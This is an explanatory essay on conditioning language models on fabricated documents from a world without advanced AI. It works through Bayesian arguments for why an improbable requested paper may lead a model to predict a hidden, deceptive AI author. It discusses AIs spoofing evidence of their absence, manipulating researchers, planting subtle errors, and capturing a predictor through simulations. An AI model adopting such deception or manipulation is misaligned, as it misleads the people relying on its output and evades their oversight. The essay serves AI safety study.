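# Hidden-AI explanations for improbable outputs in language models conditioned on AI-free worlds

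## Asking a text predictor for work from a world without advanced AI

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text to predict how a given text continues. Suppose someone gives such a model a few documents from a world that banned machine learning decades ago: a newspaper report of the treaty, an inspector's notes on a raided chip factory, the minutes of a university committee, and finally a research paper. The paper's title announces the solution of a famous open problem, but the text stops after the authors' names, and the model has to write the rest.

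AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, have discussed such requests since 2022 as a way to get useful research out of future models. If the world in the documents has no advanced AI, people must have written the paper, so a model that predicts it well should write what those people would have written. This plan could fail if the model gives weight to a hidden-AI explanation, the hypothesis that an advanced AI produced the paper even though the documents imply that none exists. Why a model would give weight to this hypothesis depends on what it is doing when it continues a text.

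### Prediction through a camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works out what follows if a language model is a predictive model, meaning that it outputs its best estimate of the text or other data that would come next, given what it has seen so far. It starts from an earlier report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which Paul Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen displaying a diamond in front of the lens, the camera still shows a diamond, so a perfect predictor of the camera gives the same answer as it would if nothing had been stolen.

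Hubinger and colleagues argue that a language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data. Things happen, people write about them, some of the writing reaches the internet, and software scrapes it, filters it and splits it into tokens, the fragments of words that the model handles. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a model that represented only the author of a text, and nothing of the world around the author, would predict badly, at least on difficult material. The argument doesn't require the model to represent everything. Extra detail about the world brings smaller and smaller gains in accuracy, and Hubinger and colleagues guess that a good predictor would represent the author's immediate environment finely and remote matters coarsely.

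The paper also assumes that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction available and does not change early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. It has no goals for the world, and any scheme in its text belongs to whoever's writing it is predicting. Whether real language models fit this description is an empirical question, and the paper lists other possibilities, from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent that only pretends to predict.

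On the predictive view, a prompt is evidence. Conditioning means restricting the predictor to the cases in which some given observation occurred, and a prompt does this by fixing the text that the camera has already recorded. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or with rewards for preferred outputs, can have the same effect. In either case, the model must first infer which hidden states of the world most likely produced the observation, then predict the next words from those states. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this backward inference with buried treasure. If we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it was very probably in the ground yesterday. The digging doesn't cause the treasure to have been there, but learning about it changes our estimate of whether it was.

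The cause a model infers from an observation depends on what else it has learned. The paper uses its first author, Evan Hubinger, as an example. Given that he is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that has learned little about him infers that he wants to go home to his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, so a model that has learned more about him cannot use that explanation and might infer a more dramatic one, such as an earthquake.

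The forward step can be just as demanding. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Arun Jose (2022) imagines a prompt which announces that an asteroid is about to strike the Earth and then introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast. To write the broadcast, a powerful predictor would have to estimate how society changes before the impact and how long beforehand communications fail. Jose stresses that such a model ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they serve a goal. If it is asked for a lot of paperclips, the most likely continuation is that somebody goes to a store and buys them.

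### A news report of a ban is not a ban

A prompt can include a newspaper article about a worldwide ban on machine learning, but the article could be false, like the picture on the thief's screen. Hubinger and colleagues call a condition on what somebody saw or wrote, such as "the camera shows a diamond", an *observation conditional*. They contrast it with a condition on what is true, such as "there is a diamond in the vault". A user of a predictive model can impose only observation conditionals, so they can condition on facts only to the extent that the observations imply them. Labeling every training document with its date and web address wouldn't change this. A prompt could then specify a real newspaper's site on a particular day, but the label would be another observation, and somebody could have faked it.

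In 2022, a reader raised the same point in a comment on Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), a forum post that started much of this discussion. The reader asked whether the prompt describes the facts of a world or only the beliefs of somebody writing in it. Jermyn answered that one could condition on the existence of physical newspapers reporting that a laboratory has solved the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend). One could also condition on hard drives containing data consistent with Reddit posts claiming that a company has perfected its interpretability tools, which show what goes on inside a model. But one could not condition on the laboratory having solved the problem or the company having perfected the tools, because he saw no way to implement those conditions. The reader replied that the newspapers would look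 the same in a world where the laboratory had made a mistake, or where a deceptive AI had led it into one.

In practice, the user conditions the model on an AI-free world by fabricating documents from it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes the procedure for a milder case, a world that suddenly agrees to put alignment first. The user writes the kinds of press statements, news articles and research publications that would be online if the agreement had happened, then adds the title of a paper, such as an overview of alignment research from 2020 to 2030. With luck, the model writes a paper that correctly summarizes what ten years of a global project would have found.

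### Why anyone wants a world without AI

One of Jermyn's readers proposed the simpler approach of asking the model for the research directly. Jermyn replied that the model only predicts the next observation or token, so nothing guarantees that it will answer a question truthfully. It produces the sort of text that tends to follow such a question. To get excellent research, one has to describe a situation in which excellent research would come next, and that raises the question of who supposedly wrote it.

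Hubinger and colleagues want the predictor to produce text that a human would have written. They think text written only by people, even rare and unusual people, is likely to be fairly safe to draw on. They emphatically do not think this about text written by AI systems, which may have bad aims and be very good at manipulation. The danger does not require the predictor itself to be brilliant. Even a human researcher would be a poor source of advice if they tried their best to write what a malevolent superintelligence would write. The paper offers no measurements to support this judgment about human and AI authors. People also write things that are wrong or dishonest, but readers have long experience with human error and deceit, which they lack with a superintelligence.

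The other attraction of conditioning is that it could save time. Much research is serial, with each step depending on the result of the one before, so adding researchers does not make it faster. One can show the model a researcher beginning a project and ask for an observation of the outcome a year later. To answer well, the model has to estimate what happened during that year. In principle, the described world could go on working for centuries, provided that nobody in it builds a dangerous AI first, which is the reason for the ban.

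A text predictor can give us only text from such a world. As Lucassen and Hubinger point out, this suits a written solution to a technical problem, which is useful wherever it is read. We would not benefit from a political victory or a generation of well-trained researchers unless somebody in the described world condensed it into a manual or a long interview.

### The textbook of the year 4000

Jermyn came to AI-free worlds after trying another approach. His post responds to Hubinger's question of whether conditioning the model in different ways could reveal if Alice, a simulated agent who looks helpful, was deceptive. Jermyn first tried what he called honeypots, prompts describing a world in which a hostile AI would benefit from revealing itself. He concluded that they might expose crude treachery but could not catch an Alice who decided to misbehave only in ways too subtle for people to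 notice. So he turned to a design without Alice, which he called "Patient Research".

The prompt describes a world that agrees in 2000 to ban research on machine learning capabilities. Its governments treat chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances and supervise any software that performs optimization as strictly as the software that flies airplanes. Hardware that cannot run unsigned programs helps enforce these rules. The ban lasts 2,000 years, during which humanity spends 2 percent of its GDP on the alignment problem. Some people break the ban, but no violation produces a system with human-level ability in any domain on a specified benchmark. In 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to align superhuman AI, with proofs that its methods work. Over the next hundred years, proof-checking machines verify the contents, and independent researchers read the book and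 find it correct to the best of their ability. The prompt ends by introducing the textbook's contents, which the model is meant to supply.

Jermyn listed these statements under the heading "Observations", but most of them are facts by the standard he set out in his reply to the reader. For example, a prompt could include only evidence, such as inspection reports and newspaper stories, that nobody secretly built a human-level system in 2,000 years. The prompt is easy to rewrite that way, but it would then show only that people had long failed to find an AI, which is weaker than establishing that none existed.

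Another commenter doubted that any model could simulate a planet for thousands of years. Jermyn replied that he was using "simulation" loosely, for a model that predicts observations as if they came from a simulation. The model he had in mind would have a detailed grasp of human thought but only a rough one of physical matters, such as the fragility of human bodies, and would not represent individual cells. This makes the idea less far-fetched, but predicting what 2,000 years of scholarship would produce would still be very hard for a model.

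Jermyn also acknowledged that the prompt describes an improbable world, because nobody can specify a probable one in any detail. He recognized that if alignment took more time or money than the prompt allowed, the most likely world fitting the description might be one where somebody had built a powerful AI anyway, or where the researchers were confused. He was not very worried about this, since one could sample several textbooks from slightly different histories, compare them, and run their proofs through one's own checker. A more worried commenter suspected that a strange, AI-averse history was most likely the work of a deceptive AI that had already taken over and was staging events for whoever was running the model. Jermyn asked why that should be more likely than people simply having done something strange. Much of the later argument is an attempt to answer his question.

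The idea developed quickly. Jose, posting on July 18, 2022, credited the underlying strategy to a writer known as Janus. Jermyn published a follow-up with tighter restrictions on July 21, and a post on August 17 that treated fine-tuning as a form of conditioning. Lucassen and Hubinger, writing on September 1, treated the commenter's suspicion as the "central puzzle" of the whole approach. Hubinger and Jermyn then wrote the long paper with Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton. It is dated January 19, 2023, and also appeared as seven forum posts that February. In the abstract, they call conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models, but also warn of potentially fatal safety problems. They keep Jermyn's core idea of predicting humans doing complex tasks in the absence of AIs, and are largely agnostic about whether to set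 the scene in the future or in an altered present.

### Weighing two explanations

Jermyn's question asks which of two explanations is likelier, and by how much. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has a form made for such comparisons. Write A and B for the two hypotheses and E for the evidence:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

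The left side is the posterior odds, which are how much likelier A is than B given the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which are how much likelier A is than B before considering the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, which is how much likelier the evidence is if A is true than if B is true.

Suppose a lamp goes out one evening, and a blown bulb is 20 times as likely to be the cause as a power cut. The prior odds of a power cut are then 1 to 20. Now you notice that the oven clock is dark too. A power cut makes this practically certain. If only the bulb has blown, the clock must have failed the same evening by coincidence, with a chance of, say, 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the posterior odds are 1,000/20, or 50 to 1 in favor of the power cut. Power cuts are still rarer than blown bulbs, but a power cut is now the more likely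 explanation because it accounts for the dark clock without a coincidence.

A model that has to continue a breakthrough paper from a supposedly AI-free world must weigh the possibility that people in that world wrote it against other explanations, including that a hidden AI wrote it. The less likely people were to produce such a paper, the more likely the hidden AI becomes relative to human authorship. If a hidden AI is the most likely explanation, the model's best prediction is whatever that AI would have written.

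## How an improbable paper becomes evidence of a hidden AI

A hidden-AI explanation is the hypothesis that the world described in the prompt contains an advanced AI, although the documents state or imply that it doesn't, and that this AI wrote the requested text or arranged the events the documents describe. Most of the literature is concerned with a malign AI, but the definition doesn't specify the AI's goals, so a friendly one that hid its existence would also fit. The hypothesis concerns only the described world, not the predictor's own aims.

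Its main competitor is the human route, on which people produced the text and no advanced AI had a hand in it.

### Where an AI could enter the story

An AI can be responsible for a predicted text in four ways, one of which involves no concealment. Hubinger and colleagues had an early GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI write a short article under the heading "The future of AI". When they then added the words "This article was written by", the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the heading, with no article in between, it continued with "Sophia". The model may have answered "an AI writer" because it recognized its own prose as typical of an AI, or because it had learned that a byline at the end of an article often belongs to a machine. Hubinger and colleagues add that fine-tuning may have inclined the model to call itself an AI. The AI was not hidden in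 this case, since the heading did not exclude AI authors and the text named one.

A hidden AI is possible if somebody builds one during the period that the prompt skips over. Suppose the documents describe a world that really has no advanced AI, and the requested paper appears 1,000 years later. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* says that such a world would probably build a misaligned AI in that time, whereas a gap of ten years might be fine. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 each year, it would be about 1 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a millennium. This danger doesn't depend on the paper being improbable, and would exist even if the user asked for a weather report from the year 3000. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that simply asking for the future is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway. A ban on machine learning is meant to deal with this case.

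A ban is much less effective against an AI that already exists when the described period begins. Such an AI could have arranged both the ban and the inspection reports that found nothing. An AI is spoofing when it produces or arranges the observations meant to show its absence. Hubinger and colleagues treat the prior probability that a spoofing AI already exists as fixed, so the user cannot lower it by asking for a shorter period or a different future.

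Finally, an AI could influence a paper that people write themselves, by giving a research group ideas or persuading a whole field to pursue a particular theory. Hubinger and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to a proposal to remove AI-written text from the training data. A model trained on the remaining text might learn never to predict an AI's writing, but a superintelligence in the described world could still manipulate people into writing what it wanted. So even an accurate human byline doesn't establish that a paper was produced without AI influence.

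### From chess to mathematics

The most likely source of a piece of work depends on who or what could have produced it at the time. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation was that exceptional people had played it. By 2022, a game with the same moves, if strong enough, almost certainly came from a computer.

A prompt might present a chess game played at the strength of a 2022 computer as the record of a 1990 match between two amateurs. Either the amateurs played far better than anyone else alive, or somebody had a machine that nobody knew about. Chess officials face a milder version of this choice when a player's moves match a computer's too closely. They have good reason to suspect a hidden computer before sudden genius, although they also know that most players don't cheat.

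In mathematics, the likely author of a very strong paper changed within months from a human to an AI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes mathematicians at a London meeting in October 2026 as nostalgic for early that year, when human-led mathematics was "the only game in town". According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers judged that AI had improved within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher. In May, OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. It then published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

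On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased model had produced them. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, and the average solution took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. One manuscript claims a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as writing, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," a prize given to at most four people every four years.

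It will take much longer to learn how many of the results are right. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised another 14. At release, the results for 127 problems came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have such proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

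Even an accompanying Lean proof does not guarantee that a paper's argument is correct. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different proof. Press accounts also disagree about outside review. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with everything else known about how far the results have been checked.

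These errors matter less for predicting who wrote the paper than for deciding whether a journal should publish it. Even a flawed paper of this kind needs an author able to write it, and an AI is the obvious candidate for a sudden batch of them from late 2026.

OpenAI did not hide that an AI had written the manuscripts, so they are not examples of a hidden AI, but they could still affect how a predictor trained on news of them treats a prompt about an AI-free world. Its training data would include good evidence that an AI can write breakthrough papers. The data would also show that a company can hold such results back, since in September OpenAI said that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems but did not name them. Hubinger and colleagues had already remarked that uncertainty about what other laboratories are doing could make a predictor rate the existence of a powerful AI as quite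 likely. This matters most for prompts set in the present, because a prompt set in 1990 doesn't raise the same suspicion unless the predictor treats the date as false.

### The update, step by step

Jermyn's commenter suspected that a strange, AI-averse history points to a hidden AI. Whether that is right depends on how rare hidden AIs are and on how strangely people would have had to behave to produce the same history without one.

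Let A be the hypothesis that there is a hidden AI, H the hypothesis that humans wrote the paper, and E everything the prompt presents as observed, including that the requested paper exists. The posterior odds of A over H are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, P(E | A) / P(E | H).

Suppose a hidden AI would be certain to bring about E, so that P(E | A) = 1, and let x be the probability that people would bring about E without one. Observing E then multiplies the odds in favor of a hidden AI by the likelihood ratio, 1/x. If people had a 1 in 100 chance of producing what the prompt describes, the odds rise a hundredfold.

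The certainty is a strong assumption. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* makes it by supposing that a manipulative AI can anticipate what users will condition on and arrange events to match. If the AI would bring about E only with probability q, the factor is q/x, as Jermyn objected in a comment on the post. When q is smaller than x, E is evidence against a hidden AI.

To get from odds to a probability, treat A and H as the only possibilities for now, leaving out the chance that the prompt is fiction or a forgery. If the prior probability of a hidden AI is π, then

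P(A | E) = π / (π + (1 − π)x)

Take π = 0.001. Nobody has measured this number in any model, and I choose it only because it makes the sums easy.

Of a million hypothetical worlds, 1,000 contain a hidden AI. The paper appears in all of these, but in only a fraction x of the other 999,000.

| Chance of the paper on the human route (x) | Human worlds with the paper | Hidden-AI worlds with the paper | Probability of a hidden AI |
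|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,990 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | about 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

The number of hidden-AI worlds is the same in every row, but they come to dominate because the number of human worlds shrinks. The two explanations are equally likely when x equals the prior odds, which are 1 to 999 here. With a prior of 0.1, they would be equally likely at x = 1/9, when people had about an 11 percent chance of writing the paper. This is why Hubinger and colleagues think that the further in the future a prompt is set, the less improbable the output must be to tip a model toward a deceptive AI, since powerful AIs are more likely to exist later on.

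An improbable paper is evidence of a hidden AI only if an AI would be more likely than people to produce it. The exact combination of 47 pages, three authors and a misprint in the second footnote is extremely unlikely, but if it is equally unlikely whether people or an AI wrote the paper, it doesn't change the odds. A strange religious revival or an odd choice of capital city would therefore be weak evidence of a hidden AI, unless an AI had some reason to want it.

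The value of x also depends on how the prompt describes the paper. Anyone can write a document called "A proof of the Riemann hypothesis", so the title alone leaves x fairly high. But x falls sharply if the prompt adds that independent experts spent years on the proof and found no mistake, or that every line passed a computer check. Such endorsements help users rule out jokes and hoaxes, but they also rule out the wrong and trivial papers that people could easily have written.

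Deadlines have a similar effect. Hubinger and colleagues consider a prompt in which a full solution to the alignment problem appears within a year. They write that a deceptive AI may seem a far-fetched source for it, but that people are also very unlikely to finish in a year, so a good predictor has to compare the two probabilities. Allowing more time makes it easier for people to find the solution, but also leaves more years in which somebody could build an AI.

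These probabilities are the model's estimates, and the user's may be quite different. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prompt about a nuclear war, which a user might include because a war would set back AI development. If the user considers war fairly likely but the model has inferred from its knowledge of international politics that war is extremely unlikely, the prompt becomes much stronger evidence of manipulation than the user intended. For predictions about the future, the user could first ask the model how likely the event is, but Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for an altered version of the present.

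### A ceiling on the update

There is a limit to how far any observation can raise any hypothesis, and it holds without assumptions about what an AI would do. For a hypothesis H of any kind and an event E with probability p,

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / p

The inequality holds because H and E cannot occur together more often than H occurs. Conditioning on an event of probability p therefore multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1/p.

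Suppose E occurs in 10,000 of the million worlds. Only 1,000 worlds contain a hidden AI, so even if E occurs in all of them, they make up a tenth of the worlds where E occurs. Observing E can therefore raise the probability of a hidden AI from 0.001 to at most 0.1.

The p in this bound is the overall probability of the event, whereas x is its probability on the human route alone. In the last row of the table, x is 0.0001 but p is about 0.0011, because the paper appears mostly in hidden-AI worlds. Dividing 0.001 by 0.0011 gives 91 percent again. The result equals the bound whenever the hypothesis makes the event certain, as it does here.

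This is partly reassuring, because a prompt describing something with an even chance of happening can at most double the probability of a hidden AI. If the model's prior for such an AI were one in a billion, a prompt describing a one-in-a-thousand event could raise it only to one in a million. The argument therefore works only if the prior isn't tiny compared with the probability of what the prompt describes. The same limit applies to the hypothesis that the prompt is fiction or a forgery.

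But a history quickly becomes less probable as it requires more unlikely steps. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 20 chance to a worldwide ban, a 1 in 10 chance to the ban lasting a century if adopted, and a 1 in 50 chance to researchers then finding the proof that the user wants. No single step is outlandish, but the probability that humans produce the proof through this history is only 1 in 10,000. Jermyn's 2,000-year ban, with its controlled chips, steady funding and verified textbook, requires far more than three such steps. Requesting it might be reasonable if long bans are plausible under the model's distribution, but the user would have to know that first.

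### When is a prompt worth the risk?

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* turns the calculation into a rule for users: never condition on an event whose probability is less than

odds(manipulative AI) × odds(success)

The first factor is the model's prior odds that a manipulative AI exists, and the second is the odds that the user would succeed by some other strategy. The post acknowledges that comparing a probability with a product of two odds looks peculiar, but the derivation is short.

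O(M) is the first factor, O(S) is the second, and x is again the probability of the event if there is no manipulative AI. Conditioning raises the odds of manipulation from O(M) to O(M)/x. The post assumes that reading text from a manipulated world is fatal, and for this rule we can generously assume that text from any other world brings success. The odds of succeeding with the prompt are then the inverse, x/O(M). Prompting beats the other strategy only if x/O(M) > O(S), or equivalently, x > O(M) × O(S).

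Suppose the prior probability of a manipulative AI is 0.001 and the user has a 75 percent chance of success without the model. The prior odds are about 0.001 and the odds of success are 3, so the threshold is about 0.003. Conditioning on an event with x = 0.002, which is below the threshold, would put the odds of manipulation at about 1 to 2. The chance of a safe text would then be 67 percent, which is worse than the 75 percent the user already has. With x = 0.01, the chance of a safe text is 91 percent, so the prompt improves the user's chances.

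The threshold is only the break-even point, and a prompt that meets it can still be far from safe. Someone with only a 10 percent chance of success by other means has odds of 1 to 9, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00011. At that point the model assigns a 90 percent probability to manipulation, yet the rule still does not forbid the prompt. The post warns that even approaching the threshold would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

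The rule also treats all failures as equally bad. That makes sense in the post's setting, where failing to solve alignment before advanced AI arrives is also a catastrophe. It would be poor advice for a mathematician who wants a theorem, because the worst result of not using the model is that they don't get the theorem this year. They should accept much less risk of manipulation than the rule allows.

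One special case shows how demanding the comparison can be. Suppose the event is that a certain plan succeeds, and the alternative is to carry out the same plan in reality. Let c be the plan's chance of success without interference from an AI, and n the model's prior probability that a world contains no manipulative AI. The chance of getting a safe text is nc / (nc + 1 − n). This is greater than c only when

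c < 2 − 1/n

When n = 0.999, simulating is better than acting for almost any plan. When n = 0.6, it is better only for plans with less than a one in three chance of working, and when n is one half or lower, it is never better. According to the 2022 post, simulation would probably be the better choice unless users had to include training data recent enough to push n below one half. Mathematical papers from an unreleased model are recent data that could lower n, although nobody knows by how much.

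### Why a weak predictor could still do harm

For this inference, the predictor only has to give some probability to the hypothesis that a superintelligent AI exists, even if it has never seen one and none exists. Hubinger and colleagues note that people today can already understand that malign superintelligent systems might exist and try to do dangerous things, and a model needs only the same understanding. If an observation is more likely with such a system than without it, conditioning on the observation raises the probability that the system exists above its prior. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to start predicting malign superintelligences before any real ones appear.

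The claim that the probability of a hidden AI should always go up is a little too strong, because an observation that an AI would be unlikely to produce would push it down. A weak model might also never draw the inference. It may have no stable estimate of how likely people were to write the paper, or it may imitate the style of the documents without inferring where they came from. The argument shows that a model with ordinary abilities can reach the hidden-AI explanation, not that every such model will.

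If it does, its lack of brilliance is only a partial protection, since even a clumsy imitation of a malign superintelligence could be written to mislead. Hubinger and colleagues extend their example from one person imitating such an AI to hundreds, and think that even this could be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. They do not describe how the imitators would cause a disaster, and the claim is hard to assess without knowing who would act on the imitators' advice.

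More modest harm is easier to picture. A single sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts, and nothing indicates that it was deliberate. A model imitating a hostile author could insert such an error without superhuman skill, and readers might struggle to catch it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. A plausible but harmful research plan for AI safety could be much harder to expose than a false proof, because software can check proofs but can't check whether a research plan is good.

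## Explanations on which the AI-free world in the prompt is false

A false-premise explanation is the hypothesis that the AI-free world in the prompt isn't real, because the prompt is fiction, a hoax, an error, a test or a simulation. The user made up the newspaper report of the ban, the inspector's notes and the committee minutes. A good predictor might infer this, or it might infer some other reason that the world in the documents doesn't exist.

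Conditioning does not by itself rule out such explanations. If the condition is that certain words appear in a document, a world where somebody published a story about a ban on machine learning satisfies it as well as a world with a real ban, and published stories are far more common than such bans.

Hubinger and colleagues class most of these possibilities as "minor challenges", which could make the output worthless but probably wouldn't lead to an existential catastrophe. They count simulation among the major challenges. Some of the minor explanations can still introduce an AI author, and those deserve more caution than an explanation such as a joke.

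### Jokes, stories and failed papers

Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would be a great title for an April Fools' post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. A user could also sensibly put this title in a serious prompt. If the model assigns most of the probability to the joke, it will write a parody. Putting a future date on the document may make this more likely. People already write posts that pretend to come from 2050, and if the model treats all its data as coming from the present, a post of this kind would account for the date.

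The output is useless because storytellers don't need to know what their characters know. A novelist can give a chemist a cure for cancer without knowing the formula. A model that predicts the novelist well will skip the formula or invent one that sounds right, even if it could have given a better answer when predicting a chemist.

If the text is fiction, it might also include the AI that the prompt was meant to exclude, since a secret machine is an obvious plot for a story about a world that banned machines. But a human would still have written it, so it would be a person's idea of what such a machine might write, which is much less worrying than a prediction of what a real one would write.

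There is some evidence that training on fiction changes what a model predicts. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia plus a collection of books. Each was trained on 2 billion words. The Wikipedia model made better predictions overall, on test material closer to its own training data, but the model also trained on fiction was consistently better at predicting personal pronouns such as "you", "he" and "her". This supports giving the fiction explanation some real prior weight, but it doesn't show how likely a current model would be to treat a particular set of treaty documents as a story.

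A paper can also be honestly mistaken or fraudulent. The world may then be as free of AI as the prompt implies, and the only false premise is that the paper contains a breakthrough. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn describes a "Confused Alice" who did well on a benchmark by luck and overconfidently believes she is the world's best alignment researcher. A model that predicts her will write a confident paper with a mistake in it. If the model predicts a fraud instead, the mistakes will be harder to find because the supposed author has tried to hide them.

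Such a paper can do more damage than a parody if somebody relies on it. But this kind of harm would be familiar, since journals already publish mistaken and fraudulent work by people.

### Documents with the wrong date

A real document can have a false date. For example, a website might move to new software that stamps every old post with the date of the move. A model trained on such errors should give some probability to the hypothesis that a paper dated 1995 was written in another year, and under that hypothesis it will write text that fits that other year.

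If the most likely true year is 1985, the user gets an older paper than they wanted. If it is 2026, an unusually strong mathematical paper might well come from an AI like the one behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and the model may predict that AI's writing. The user would then get AI-written text from a prompt designed to exclude it, even though nobody has hidden an AI or spoofed evidence. So the danger of a wrong date depends on what could write such papers in the document's true year.

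### Prompts that the model recognizes as prompts

The correct explanation of the documents in the prompt is that somebody wrote them to get a prediction from the model. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if a prompt is improbable enough, a model may assign this explanation a higher probability than the events the prompt describes, especially because its training data will probably contain prompts that people wrote for other models.

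The model could then predict how the user would have continued a longer prompt. Instead of the research paper, the user might get another inspection report, or an instruction to keep the paper under 3,000 words. A model that predicts the internet perfectly could do the same if it infers that the documents most likely appear in an online collection of prompts. Fine-tuning the model on documents from the AI-free world doesn't avoid the problem, because the user still has to ask a question at the end, and the model could respond by making the question longer.

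One remedy is to make the prompt indistinguishable from real observations. The user could have a second model classify documents as genuine or fabricated, and keep only the fabrications it classifies as genuine. The second model must be at least as good at spotting fakes as the model receiving the prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that such disguises will work, because some features of the world are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but anyone who has them can check them with a single multiplication. A user who cannot find the primes cannot include them in a fabricated document, even if people in the described future would know them. The user can leave the primes out, and the model will then average over what they might be. But if the prompt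 omits exactly the details that are hard to fake, the pattern of omissions could itself reveal that the prompt is fabricated.

Inconsistencies can also expose a fabrication. If a video subtly violates the laws of physics, a model may infer that it is an animated film. Two newspaper reports that disagree about who signed a treaty could suggest that a careless novelist wrote them. Hubinger and colleagues consider having another AI produce more consistent observations, but the model might then recognize that AI's work and start predicting its output. To avoid this, they suggest conditioning on a verdict about an observation instead of the observation itself, such as an image classifier reporting a dog, which leaves the model to fill in a consistent picture.

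The other remedy is a model that recognizes the prompt as a prompt and still answers as if the described events had happened. Hubinger and colleagues consider this more promising and at least plausible, but they are unsure whether training would favor it over a model that extends prompts. They also expect developers to work on the problem for commercial reasons, since hardly anyone wants a model that continues their question instead of answering it.

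Chat assistants normally answer a question instead of extending it. But an assistant asked to continue a paper from the world where AI is banned may be producing what an assistant would write for a user who wants such a paper, rather than estimating what people in that world would have written. In that case, it has recognized the prompt and cooperated, but its answer doesn't come from the human researchers the user had in mind.

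### Text that the model wrote itself

Language models usually generate text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text the model continues. By the tenth page of a paper, the model has written most of the text it is continuing. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model might recognize this text as its own, or infer from an unlikely prompt that it had written the prompt too. They think this is a real possibility because detecting its own writing may be easier for a model than producing writing it couldn't detect.

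If the model is predicting what it will write next, the prediction task no longer constrains the output, because anything the model writes is a correct prediction. It could continue the proof, repeat one sentence for a page or switch to a recipe. Hubinger and colleagues regard this lack of constraint as another problem that developers must solve anyway, since such a model would be useless for almost everything.

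It is more dangerous if the model goes from inferring that it wrote the text to inferring that an AI did, because this can lead it to predict AI authors in general. The same thing can happen if a user takes a year's worth of research from one answer and presents it in the next prompt as if it existed today. Hubinger and colleagues expect that after enough repetitions the model would correctly infer that a predictive model like itself had produced the research. They still consider this dangerous, because the model may judge that the predictor was most likely misaligned.

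### A simulation whose operators control the data

The earlier explanations all place the source of the training data in the ordinary world. Under the simulation explanation, the data come from a computer simulation, and whoever runs it can decide what the data will show next. A predictor that accepts this explanation might continue the research paper normally for several pages and then predict that the operators change the world. Hubinger and colleagues call this failure "anthropic capture".

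A future malign AI might run many simulations of the predictor to influence it. Suppose the predictor expects 999 simulated copies of itself for every real one, cannot tell which it is, and gives each the same probability. It then assigns a probability of 99.9 percent to being in a simulation. If it expects the malign AI to follow a certain prompt with a certain text in those simulations, that text becomes its best prediction, even when the real predictor receives the prompt. The simulations don't need to exist yet, because the effect comes from the predictor's expectations about them.

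Whether this can happen depends on what the model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might represent its "camera", the process that turns the world into the model's data.

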